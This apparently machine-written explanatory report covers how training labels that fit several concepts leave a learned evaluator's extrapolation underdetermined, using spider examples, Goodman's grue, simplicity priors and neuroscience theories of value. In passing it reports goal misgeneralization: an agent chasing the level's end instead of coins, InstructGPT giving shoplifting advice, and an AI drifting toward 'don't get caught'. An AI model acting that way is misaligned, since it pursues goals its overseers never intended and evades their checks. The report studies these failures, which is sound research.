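# Which Concept a Learned Evaluator Tracks When Its Training Labels Fit Several

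## How the same labels can fit several concepts

Animals and many AI systems learn from examples what to seek and what to avoid. A rat that gets a shock in one corner of its cage learns to keep away from that corner. A company that builds a chatbot collects people's judgements of its answers and trains it toward the answers they liked. In both cases the learner is trained on particular events but also comes to judge new ones, including some unlike anything in its past. A limited set of examples nearly always fits more than one general concept, so the examples alone do not determine which one the learner acquires.

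### Evaluators and where their labels come from

An evaluator is any learned system that scores situations, plans or outputs as good or bad. Examples include the circuitry behind a person's unease at the thought of an unpaid bill and the part of a chess program that has learned to estimate which side is winning. Evaluators learn from labels, which are training signals that each go with one concrete case. The sweet taste of a particular berry is a label for a brain, and a human rater's preference for one answer over another is a label for a language model.

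Some of the brain's labels are innate signals, such as the pain of a burn, which come from circuitry that the genome specifies. The nearest equivalent in a machine is a signal that programmers fix before training, such as the score in a video game. An essay in Asterisk explains how Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, bases a theory of the whole brain on the distinction between innate and learned circuitry. In his theory, a learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth and picks up patterns from experience. A steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, stays mostly fixed through life and sends out the signals that train the rest. The essay calls the theory promising but concedes that its details are far from validated.

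Three more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The reward function is the rule that produces the training signal. In a small computer game used for experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the reward function gives one point for collecting an apple and takes one away for colliding with a monster. The brain's counterpart is whatever innate rule makes food and warmth feel rewarding.

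A value function is a learned estimate of future reward, which the learner uses to choose between plans. A driver who pictures an icy shortcut and feels reluctant is using something similar, and so is a game-playing program that compares moves by the score it expects from each. There is some evidence for this parallel from neuroscience, since the responses of certain dopamine neurons closely match the errors that such an estimate would make. Because a value function scores events in advance, including some that never happen, it can be wrong about events that the reward function, which scores what has happened, has never scored.

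A reward model is a network that developers train on human or AI preferences to score another model's outputs. For example, programmers might compare pairs of code changes and say which is better. These comparisons train the reward model, and its scores then train the system that writes the code. Songbirds may learn to sing in a similar way. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practises thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered one. According to Byrnes, the bird's brain first learns an evaluator for closeness to the older bird's song, then uses that evaluator to train its own singing.

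### Three features of a spider

Suppose a learner can detect only three yes/no features of a situation: whether a spider shape is in view, whether a spider is nearby, and whether the spider is dangerous. These features make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. An evaluator either raises an alarm or doesn't in each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible evaluators. Many of them are absurd, such as one that raises the alarm only when a harmless spider is nearby but no spider shape is in view.

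On most days, all three features are absent and nothing bad happens to the learner. On a few days, a venomous spider sits in plain view on the learner's arm, so all three features are present, and the spider bites. Two of the eight situations now have labels. An evaluator can label the other six either way without contradicting the learner's experience, so 2⁶ = 64 evaluators still fit perfectly. Three of the 64 each follow a single feature, and these three disagree as soon as the learner meets any of the six unlabeled situations.

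| Situation | Evaluator that tracks the shape | Evaluator that tracks nearness | Evaluator that tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a spider | alarm | calm | calm |
| Harmless garden spider in plain view | alarm | alarm | calm |
| Venomous spider behind the viewer | calm | alarm | alarm |

If the point of the lesson was danger, then danger is the intended concept, the one the labels were meant to teach. Shape and nearness are correlates, which are different concepts that agree with the intended one on every labelled case. Underdetermination is the condition in which labels fit more than one concept. The garden spider is a diverging case, one where the intended concept and a correlate lead to different verdicts. An evaluator's extrapolation is its verdicts on cases unlike any labelled one.

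For each of the six unlabelled situations, 32 of the surviving evaluators raise the alarm and 32 do not, so the labels alone give no evidence about which response is correct. A thousand more bites from spiders in plain view would leave the count at 64, but a label on a new kind of case would reduce it. If a garden spider walks over the learner's hand and does no harm, half of the survivors are ruled out, including the shape-tracker and the nearness-tracker. The danger-tracker remains, but so does an evaluator that raises the alarm only when all three features are present, and which therefore misses the venomous spider behind the viewer. In general, with *n* yes/no features and labels on *k* distinct situations, the number of evaluators that still fit is 2 to the power (2ⁿ − *k*). Ten features make 1,024 situations, so a learner with correct labels on 1,000 of them would still have more than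 16 million evaluators to choose from.

Any real learner favors some of these candidate concepts over others. Shah and colleagues describe the general case as two functions that both do well on the training data but differ afterwards. They say that which one is learned depends on the learner's inductive biases (its built-in leanings) and on accidents such as the random settings from which training starts. The usual proposed tie-breaker is a bias toward simpler concepts, though the three leading candidates in the spider example each use just one feature.

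The example is also simplified, because it gives the learner three ready-made features. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in the podcast interview AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He considers images in which one handwritten digit stands above another, always a zero over a zero or a one over a one. People see two features that could determine the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, since every curve of every digit would do. Armstrong suggests that unlabelled images can narrow these down. If the learner then sees many images of a zero over a one, it can learn that the top and bottom digits vary independently and that these are the two candidates worth keeping. It still can't learn from those images which of the two the labels referred to. Similarly, a learner that sees many spider photographs, with no consequences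 attached, can learn to separate shape from nearness but not which of them the labels referred to.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green equally supports the claim that all emeralds are grue. The two claims disagree about emeralds first examined after *t*. Banning predicates that mention a time does not solve the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry shows, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention *t* to define "green".

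Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue": people have used it far more often in past predictions, successful or not, so the hypothesis that uses "green" is preferred. This rules out "grue" but does little to settle the spider case, because "spider-shaped", "nearby" and "dangerous" are all ordinary concepts. When two conflicting hypotheses both have support and neither overrides the other, Goodman's scheme licenses neither, but an animal with a spider on its hand still has to respond.

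Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, thinks Goodman's riddle is less new than it seems. Hume had already pointed out that past patterns can continue in many ways, using the example of bread, which has always nourished us but might not tomorrow. Goodman added an argument from symmetry that no account of induction could ever choose between green and grue. Norton replies that the symmetry holds only in contrived settings. In ordinary ones, further facts distinguish green from grue, and a decent account of induction can use them. This reply applies only partly to learned evaluators. A learner with information about how venom works has further facts to use and may well treat danger as the likelier concept, but a learner with only the bites and the three features has no such facts.

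### Wrong labels and too few labels

A learner can end up with the wrong concept for two reasons. One is that the labels may be wrong. For example, a parent who shrieks at every house spider teaches a child that harmless spiders are bad, and a child who comes to believe this has correctly learned what the parent taught. The other is that the labels may all be right but cover too few kinds of cases to rule out features that merely correlate with the intended concept.

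*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers wanted, from goal misgeneralization, in which a learned goal looks right during training but turns out wrong afterwards. Its example of misgeneralization is a game agent that receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. The reward is exactly what the designers intended, but during training the coin was closely associated with the end of the level, and the agent learned to go there.

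Shah and colleagues distinguish the two failures by their feedback, which is incorrect in the first and underspecified in the second. They use the term goal misgeneralization only when the agent still acts competently in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if a system plans ahead with a learned reward model that is systematically biased, improving the system's predictions about the world can make its behaviour worse, because it then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

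This report is about the second failure, in which the labels are correct but fit several concepts. When the labels are wrong, even an evaluator that follows them faithfully misses the intended concept, so we can learn little from its mistakes about which concept it would track when several fit.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* separates failures caused primarily by incorrect rewards from those caused primarily by the learner's inductive biases, but the distinction is not always sharp. Suppose one label in a thousand is wrong and the learner settles on a correlate that happens to agree with the wrong one. Both the wrong label and the learner's biases contributed to the failure, and there is no obvious number of wrong labels at which the primary cause changes from the biases to the labels.

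Shah and colleagues discuss a possible example in InstructGPT, a language model that its developers tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. The training questions may have been nearly all innocent, leaving too few labels to distinguish "give an informative answer" from "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, which would make the labels themselves wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed on such questions. Shah and colleagues did not determine which explanation was correct.

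In *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017) showed 16 six-month-old infants photographs of spiders and flowers, matched for colour, size and brightness, and measured the infants' pupils, which widen with arousal. The pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers. Hoehl and colleagues took this as support for an evolved mechanism sensitive to spiders.

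The evidence that infants have an evolved fear of snakes and spiders is thin. Pupils widen for many reasons besides fear, and Hoehl and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that infants respond to animals in general. Pupil responses to snakes and fish did not differ when the same infants saw both, and a difference appeared only in a second study with separate groups of infants. Denzer (2018), in a commentary on *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, disputed the conclusion, partly because the paper offered no zoological or fossil evidence that spiders had threatened early primates.

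Still, suppose the response is innate and also serves as a training signal, which the study did not test. Every spider in the study was a picture on a screen, neither nearby nor dangerous. The signal would label such a picture "alarm", which is wrong if the concept is danger but right if it is the spider's shape. Natural selection has no intentions that could decide between the two, so for a brain, "intended concept" is always loose shorthand for what made a signal useful to ancestors.

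### Why abstract cases are the hard ones

Some cases, unlike a photograph or a garden spider, could not have received a label. The Asterisk essay describes a person who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work they admire. The steering subsystem has some senses of its own, such as the superior colliculus, an old and mostly innate visual structure that detects motion, faces and threats. But it cannot detect an important scientist, a category that exists only in the learned part of the brain and only in people from certain societies. Innate circuitry therefore cannot have scored "looking foolish in front of an important scientist" directly, yet the person feels shame quickly and strongly. Byrnes proposes an explanation for this. A venomous spider behind the viewer poses a smaller version of the same puzzle, because no innate detector can see it.

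Human raters are more flexible than a brainstem because they can judge anything described to them, but they judge only the cases they are shown. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book whatever she prefers" led to the same booking every time, and no rater would have thought to score a dinner invitation during a pandemic. The absence of a pandemic was one of countless fixed features of the training period, along with cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war.

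The natural remedy is more varied training, which works where someone can foresee the variation. Shah and colleagues also consider a learner that keeps every function that fits its data and defers to a human whenever the functions disagree. They warn that this may be too cautious. In the spider example, the 64 evaluators that fit the labels disagree about all six unlabelled situations, so a learner that required unanimity would ask for help with every new situation.

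When the intended concept is abstract, it may also fail to settle some cases. Armstrong's example is temperature. The old notion of a hot day has two legitimate successors, a quantity in physics and a fact about how people feel, and the old notion doesn't determine which is the right one. Values can split in the same way, though Armstrong thinks they sometimes extend well. He traces a fairly straight line from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women, a conclusion its writers did not intend. In his view, there is no finished essence of human value in such cases for an evaluator to match or miss. Two people could then agree about every case either has met and still disagree about the next, without either having misread the labels.

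## Arguments about how innate signals shape abstract values

People feel shame in front of a scientist they admire, fear death and care about strangers they will never meet, yet none of these feelings has an obvious innate detector. Several writers have proposed hypotheses about how a small set of innate signals could produce values about such abstract things. Most of these hypotheses come from forum posts, blog essays and talks, and the writers rely more on analogies, thought experiments and existing neuroscience than on new tests.

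### Can the genome point at a learned concept?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that the genome mostly cannot specify circuits that detect abstract thoughts. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees, and they expect it to learn a concept of a tree much like ours. Before training, they don't know which parts of the network will encode that concept or in what form, so they can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner thinks the genome faces the same obstacle with a brain. A person's concept of death forms during life, in a place and format that the genome doesn't fix, so no inherited circuit can fire exactly when the person thinks about death. He says the same of thoughts about seeking power, being cheated, one's family and someone else's higher status.

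Turner denies only that the genome can specify detectors for learned concepts. Nerve cells from the eye reach the brain at predictable places, so the genome can specify a circuit that detects a cute face and issues a reward. It can also set how different regions learn. Fear of death would then need another source, and one defender of his argument suggested that it comes easily to people who value other things, because they can see that death would put an end to those things. The defender would also hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, and evolution surely didn't build in that particular aversion.

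One objection is that concepts may form in roughly the same place in most brains, so an inherited circuit could connect to the usual spot. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop a very different brain layout. A circuit wired to the spot where sighted people represent other people would connect to something else in a blind person. If that circuit were the reason people care about each other, blind people should care less, but they do not. Turner once put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at about 8%, and later at 3%. Both figures are personal judgements, with no calculation behind them.

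The most developed reply, from another researcher on the same forum, is that the genome could use a few stored examples to pick out a concept without specifying where the brain represents it. The genome would encode something like ten pictures of trees in compressed form. Once the brain had matured, an innate process would find the neurons that respond most strongly to all ten and attach a reward to them. For death, the examples might be whatever follows severe illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. The researcher did not think that brains literally store tree pictures, and expected only a few concepts to work this way. Turner thought such schemes resemble ideas for controlling AI that sound plausible but fail when tried.

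Even if the scheme works, the stored examples are labels, and like other labels they fit several concepts. Ten pictures of trees also show foliage and daylight, and the neurons that respond most strongly to them might encode foliage or daylight instead of trees. The researcher accepts something close to this, holding that the concept only needs to be correct in the cases that mattered to our ancestors and can vary from person to person elsewhere. For example, people disagree about whether ghosts exist, but nearly everyone agrees that the dead have little further influence on events.

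If the genome pointed to death through stored examples, children should come to fear death about as soon as they understand it. A critic of the scheme claims that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. Systematic evidence of this would count against stored examples, at least for death. A genetic variant whose only effect was to change how its carriers think about, say, seeking power would be strong evidence against Turner's view. The commenter who proposed this test conceded that it would be hard to show that the variant had no other effect. Evidence that personality runs in families would not be enough, because genes could cause this by strengthening some innate signals and weakening others.

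Another critic thought the search for a concept's address in the brain was misguided. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that regulated hunger, threat and mating. Newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce, so a concept that helps predict danger becomes linked to the fear response through ordinary learning. Merely thinking about a menacing person with a weapon sets off the same signals. Turner replied that he expects some of this to happen but knows of no evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

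### A predictor that can set off the reaction itself

Byrnes has a more detailed model in which prediction links innate signals to thoughts. He describes it in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), mostly as a way to think about future AI systems that learn as brains do. A hardwired detector, such as a brainstem circuit that responds to the sight of a spider, triggers physiological arousal. A second circuit learns to predict that arousal. Its inputs include activity elsewhere in the brain, so whatever the person perceives or thinks just before the arousal can come to predict it.

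Third, in the model, the predictor's output also feeds back into the reaction. A strong enough prediction triggers arousal even when the detector has registered nothing. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode" and likens it to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

*Reward Function Design* (2025) applies the model to a hidden spider, which no innate detector can pick up. A hidden spider shares concepts and associations with a visible one, and a learner could generalize from that similarity in meaning either downstream or upstream of the reward signal. If it generalizes downstream, the value function learns a low score for visible spiders and gives hidden ones a similar score. If it generalizes upstream, the predictor responds to the thought of a hidden spider as it does to the sight of a visible one, and the learner receives an actual negative reward.

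The difference shows up over time. A simple learning rule for the value function is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the current value, r is the reward that arrives and α is the learning rate. Suppose that, by resemblance, a hidden spider starts with V = −1, that α = 0.1, and that each encounter with a hidden spider brings no reward at all, so r = 0. The first encounter moves V to −0.9 and the second to −0.81. After *n* encounters V is −(0.9)ⁿ, which is about −0.12 after 20. A learner that generalized only downstream would soon be at ease with hidden spiders. In Byrnes's illustration, you would see the spider, close your eyes and feel better.

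With upstream generalization, the predictor assigns a reward of −1 to the thought of the hidden spider, so the error r − V is zero and V stays at −1.

But the predictor also learns, and the detector does not fire when the spider is hidden. If the predictor learned only from the detector's output, its response would fade at the same rate as the value function, and the dread would fade soon after. Byrnes's model therefore needs the predictor to update little or not at all when the detector is not firing. Deferring to the predictor achieves this. The predictor learns from the reaction that actually occurs, and in this mode it caused that reaction, so its error is zero.

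The result depends a good deal on how complete the deferral is. The middle column below shows a case where nine-tenths of the reaction comes from the predictor and one-tenth from the silent detector. With the same learning rate of 0.1, the predictor loses 1% of its strength per encounter.

| Encounters with a hidden spider | Value function, downstream generalization only | Predictor that supplies 90% of the reaction | Predictor with its updates off |
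|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.59 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| 20 | −0.12 | −0.82 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | −0.37 | −1.00 |

To keep half its strength over a thousand encounters, the predictor would have to supply more than 99% of the reaction. Byrnes thinks some fears survive thousands of repetitions. He cites the essayist Scott Alexander, who calls them trapped priors. On this account, if just the idea of a spider causes strong arousal, nothing in the brain registers that garden spiders are harmless, and the fear may persist until carefully designed exposure therapy removes it.

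The spider is not the best test of upstream generalization, however, because people have another reason to avoid spiders they can't see: they know that spiders bite. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that much of what we value works this way. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show it, and he is confident that a cousin of the French president, a complete stranger to him, feels the same. His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

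V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is whatever value the outcome has in itself, and each Impact term is the difference that the outcome makes to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. Suppose a sting is worth −10, the chance of a sting is 30% with a scorpion in the room and zero without one, and the scorpion has no value in itself. The scorpion's value is then 0.3 × (−10) = −3, although no label ever involved a scorpion.

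This kind of inference can extend to unprecedented cases, including new kinds of catastrophe, if the person's beliefs about cause and effect are sound. It has to start from some outcomes that matter in themselves, which the formula takes as given. If people still dreaded a scorpion after learning that it was a plastic model, that would be evidence against the account, because the dread would no longer follow from anything else they value.

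### Compassion for people who are absent

Testing whether feelings can persist without such practical reasons requires a case in which the person has nothing to lose. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of deals. On the first day, he accepts an offer to prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV in exchange for the being putting an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien, who is so far away that nothing done to it could ever affect Byrnes. The deals get worse, and by the tenth day the being is offering a bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. Byrnes refuses, even though nobody would ever know.

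If compassion could be trained only by consequences the person experiences, Byrnes would benefit from each of these deals, and his reluctance would wear off like the dread in the first column of the table. He expects an AI whose reward function scores only visible behaviour to drift in this way, toward "don't get caught". He thinks people stay reluctant because thinking about the aliens' suffering triggers a real negative reward, as immediate as the one from stubbing a toe.

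Byrnes proposes that people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. A predictor learns from these detectors while people are present. When nobody is present, its learning rate falls to zero, but it keeps responding to thoughts, including the thought of someone in pain. A person who profits from harming an absent friend therefore doesn't learn to feel fine about it. Byrnes calls this story oversimplified.

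Byrnes's account is better at explaining why a learned feeling lasts than which concept the feeling attaches to. His aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so his detectors would not respond to them. The predictor's labels all came from human beings, and they fit "human", "creature with a face" and "anything that can suffer" equally well. His refusal on the tenth day requires something like "anything that can suffer". Switching off the updates would preserve whichever concept the predictor had learned, along with mistakes such as the fear of garden spiders. Byrnes acknowledges this drawback. He uses "goal misgeneralization" for motivations that go wrong for lack of updates, and "specification gaming" (exploiting flaws in the reward function) for motivations that updates make worse. He also doubts that fuzzy concepts such as human flourishing extend predictably to new situations.

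The alien example is weak evidence because it shows only what Byrnes expects he would do. One commenter guessed that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and thought the police and our dependence on one another explain more good behaviour than social instincts do. Byrnes agreed. He offers compassion as proof that such a motive can exist and makes no claim about how common it is.

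A better test would measure bodily responses while people repeatedly profit from harm to an absent person. If updates are paused, the response should hold steady over many rounds and change much more readily when the victim is in the room. A response that faded at the same rate in both conditions would count against the model, although researchers would have to separate learning from habituation. The closest existing work is on learned fear, where volunteers receive a few shocks and then encounter new stimuli.

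People can also protect a value by staying away from whatever would change it. Many people avoid addictive drugs they have never tried. As Byrnes describes it, the reward function would score the drug highly, but the value function scores it low, and that low score persists because the person never takes the drug. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. But a teenager who has never used heroin learned that addiction is bad from other people, not from an innate signal.

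### Values learned from language and culture

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, draws heavily on Byrnes but puts more emphasis on culture. In his account, the cortex learns concepts such as fairness much as a language model does, by predicting what people say and do. Parents and peers often talk about values, so these concepts become prominent, and the brain's reward system then learns to treat them as good or bad. Innate drives dominate when someone is hungry or cold, but a person with food and shelter gets few strong rewards in a day and relies on a general sense of what one ought to do, which comes mostly from the surrounding culture.

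Approval also spreads between concepts that often appear together, because the brain learns to represent them more similarly. Millidge uses this to explain why logically unrelated political opinions are often held together, and why repetition works as propaganda. He saw a parallel in an early version of ChatGPT, which would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not one about Donald Trump. He doubted that anyone had rated such songs during training, but he was guessing, because OpenAI had kept its data confidential.

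If Millidge is right, abstract cases get labels through language. A parent who says that garden spiders are harmless labels a case where the candidate concepts disagree, without the child being bitten. The child's evaluator then depends heavily on which ideas are associated in the speech the child hears, and those associations can also mislead it.

His main historical evidence is slavery, which he raises in the discussion beneath *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He says almost nobody objected to it until the eighteenth century, though many people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer. He gives no historical sources, and "almost nobody" is probably too strong, but acceptance was undoubtedly widespread. This is hard to explain with Byrnes's model, because enslaved people were physically present, so their faces and voices should have triggered the innate detectors and compassion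 should have been at its strongest.

Byrnes makes two main replies. First, indifference is the default and needs no special explanation, whereas compassion does. He is indifferent to countless things, such as whether trees have an even number of leaves. Second, people absorb culture, especially the habits of those they regard as high in status, because innate drives make them want to. Moral movements also appeal to motives people already have, such as compassion, spite and righteous indignation, and no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. He adds that where people end up is "a complicated question, and perhaps underdetermined".

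Indifference to leaves is a poor comparison for indifference to a person crying in the same room, because in Byrnes's own model the crying person triggers the detector. If someone stays indifferent, something must have overridden the response, and teaching and imitation are obvious candidates. The leaves example still shows that culture can't attach strong feelings to just anything. Together, the two cases suggest that innate signals may supply the motive while culture strongly influences whom it covers.

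The two accounts also differ on how easily knowledge can change a feeling. Millidge holds that the cortex can override crude signals from older brain regions, and he points out that people fear a real snake but not a photograph of one. Byrnes's model better explains why someone who knows that a garden spider is harmless still panics. Each account has trouble with the other's example, so it remains unclear when the cortex can override these signals.

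Evidence from twins doesn't settle how innate signals shape abstract values. Byrnes notes that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities, and that they are about as similar when they grow up in different families within one country as when they grow up together. But these twins share a language and most of a culture, and Byrnes expects that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had lived among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would have had quite different goals. Children adopted into a distant culture would be a better test. If their moral views followed those of their birth parents instead of the people around them, that would be evidence against Millidge's account. Psychopathy is already a problem for a strong version of that account, because people with the condition can learn their culture's moral vocabulary without feeling much of the compassion that usually goes with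 it.

### Reward as evidence about value

All of these accounts leave open how reward relates to what a person values. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) starts from the standard theory, in which reward is both the signal that updates the learner's estimates and the thing the learner tries to maximize. If reward means innate signals from food, sex and bodily harm, then love and science are only means to those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If reward means achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, then learning can't easily explain where those goals came from, since learning already needs a target.

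His solution is to treat a reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. The mind tries to estimate and obtain basic value, not the signal. He compares this to sight, where signals from the retina inform us about distance but are not themselves what we see. Pleasure from a button would be like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. Other information can also change a valuation directly. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting anything new.

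The agent holds a probability distribution over hypotheses about basic value and updates it by Bayes' rule after each signal. Suppose it gives equal odds to "sweetness is what matters" and "nourishment is what matters", and every food so far has been both sweet and nourishing. Both hypotheses predict the same signals, so the odds are still even after a thousand meals. The agent then tries an artificial sweetener, which tastes sweet but doesn't nourish. If the agent believes that a pleasant taste occurs 90% of the time when basic value is present and 10% of the time when it is absent, one pleasant taste raises the probability of "sweetness" from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If nourishment is what matters, the first food that distinguished the two hypotheses has moved the agent toward the wrong one.

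De Font-Reaulx recognizes that his result, that the estimates converge on the truth, holds only if the signals are not systematically misleading. It fails, for example, for an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. Treating reward as evidence helps such an agent only if it has some independent reason to distrust the signal, like the calorie count on the donut. An unsigned comment beneath *Reward Function Design* suggests that treating reward as evidence may also make an agent more careful, since an agent unsure whether its rewards are accurate would hesitate before irreversible actions that later evidence might show were mistakes.

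The difficulty is in saying what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx says he doesn't need to believe that values exist objectively. On his view, basic value is whatever plays a certain role in a mind, and we could fully explain why a man named Kurt pursues holiness even if nothing is holy. But a signal can be misleading only if there is some fact for it to misrepresent. If that fact is in Kurt's mind, then something in his genes or his history put it there, and we still have to explain how innate signals came to favour one concept over another.

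If taken as a description of actual people, the proposal also predicts that they will want a reward less once they learn that its source is artificial. People with addictions often know where the pleasure comes from and crave it anyway. De Font-Reaulx's claim about pleasure buttons concerns a rational agent, so these cravings don't refute it, but the more common they are, the less we can learn from it about ordinary brains.

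Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also argues that a person's values include more than reward, but she looks for the rest in how people divide up their options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and became an atheist. Masha's conscious thoughts, feelings and choices are now secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might have chosen a different meal. Aronowitz argues that Masha's old values survive in the question she asks and still influence what she does.

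This affects extrapolation because a learner assigns values to the categories it uses. If a mild dairy meal is rewarding, Masha will value other dairy meals more, while someone who sorts food by spice will value other mild meals more. The same labels therefore lead them to judge the next meal differently, even if their innate signals are identical. Part of Aronowitz's evidence that background affects how people divide up experience is a study in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press when a moving object changed direction, which matches how French uses verbs of motion.

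That study concerns language. Aronowitz knows of no research on whether abandoned values persist in the way she describes, though she notes that memories often update slowly. Researchers could test this in people who have left a religion. If the old distinctions disappeared from their planning as soon as their stated values changed, that would count against her view.

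## What simplicity can and cannot settle in theory

When labels fit several concepts, a bias toward simpler ones helps only if the simplest concept that fits is the intended one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) explain why an AI developer might hope for this. If the feedback is close enough to human values, the simplest way to fit it is to adopt the behaviour the developer intended, because also copying the raters' mistakes would add complexity.

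The hope depends on the learner preferring simple concepts and on the intended concept being simpler than its correlates. The first condition has decent evidence, but the second is much less certain.

### Simplicity in bits

The description length of a concept is the number of bits in the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that gives the concept's verdict on any case. A simplicity prior gives a concept of length L a starting probability proportional to 2^(−L). The formula comes from imagining that someone writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, so each additional bit halves the chance of producing a particular program.

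Suppose "spider-shaped" takes 12 bits to describe and "dangerous" takes 20, because danger depends on the species and on whether there is glass in the way. The prior odds are then 2^(−12) to 2^(−20), or 2⁸ = 256 to 1, in favour of shape, the correlate.

The learner updates these odds by Bayes' rule, multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two concepts give each label. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, so a concept gives probability 0.95 to a label that agrees with it and 0.05 to one that doesn't. Shape and danger both predict a bite from a venomous spider in plain view with probability 0.95, so the odds stay at 256 to 1 however many such bites the learner sees.

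However, if a garden spider walks over the learner's hand, a harmless outcome has probability 0.95 under the danger concept and 0.05 under the shape concept, so observing one moves the odds by a factor of 19 toward danger. Two such encounters move them by 19 × 19 = 361, which is enough to overturn the factor of 256 in favor of shape.

| Diverging labels | Odds if 5% of labels are wrong | Odds if 20% of labels are wrong |
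|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 to 1 for shape | 256 to 1 for shape |
| 1 | 13 to 1 for shape | 64 to 1 for shape |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 for danger | 16 to 1 for shape |
| 3 | 27 to 1 for danger | 4 to 1 for shape |
| 4 | 509 to 1 for danger | even |

With an error rate of 5%, each diverging label provides log₂ 19, or about 4.2, bits of evidence. A correlate that was 100 bits simpler than the intended concept would start with odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 in its favor, yet 24 diverging labels would outweigh those odds. A simplicity prior is therefore easy to overcome with diverging labels, but it alone decides between the two concepts when nobody can supply any.

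The calculation makes two assumptions that often fail. First, multiplying by 19 each time assumes that the errors are independent, but if one frightened parent supplied both labels, the second label adds little evidence. Second, the calculation assumes that each concept predicts only the labels, not which cases turn up. People sometimes draw conclusions from the choice of cases too, favouring a narrower concept when all the examples fall inside it.

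### Lengths depend on the language

The figures of 12 and 20 bits assume a language in which a spider's shape is easy to describe. Another language might have a short word for danger and no words for legs or bodies, so that "dangerous" takes 10 bits and "spider-shaped" takes 22. The prior odds are then 4,096 to 1 in favor of danger, and a learner with the same labels and the same rule reaches the opposite conclusion. Goodman's speakers who grew up with "grue" are in the same position, since for them "green" is the longer description.

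A standard theorem limits how much two general-purpose languages can disagree about a concept's description length. A program in one language will run in the other if it comes with an interpreter, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of an interpreter. That bound is the same for every concept, but it may be hundreds or thousands of bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the languages agree on which of two concepts is simpler only when the concepts' lengths are very far apart, and a gap of eight bits is too small.

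The prediction that a learner prefers the simplest concept is incomplete until someone specifies the learner's language. Inherited wiring and earlier experience set an animal's language, while a neural network's depends on its architecture, the form of its inputs and whatever it has already learned.

### What randomly initialised networks favour

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, which usually start at random values. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function from inputs to outputs. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that a disproportionate share of settings compute simple functions, so a network with random weights will probably compute something simple even before training.

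A single artificial neuron is enough to show the effect. Its inputs are shape, nearness and danger, the three yes/no features from the spider example. It adds up the weights of the features that are present and raises the alarm if the total is above zero. If coin tosses decided the verdict for each of the eight combinations of features, each of the 256 possible evaluators would have probability 1/256. If each weight is instead drawn at random between −1 and 1, "never raise the alarm" has probability 1/8, because it only requires all three weights to be negative. "Raise the alarm if any feature is present" also has probability 1/8. "Raise the alarm if an odd number of features is present" has probability zero, because no choice of weights produces it.

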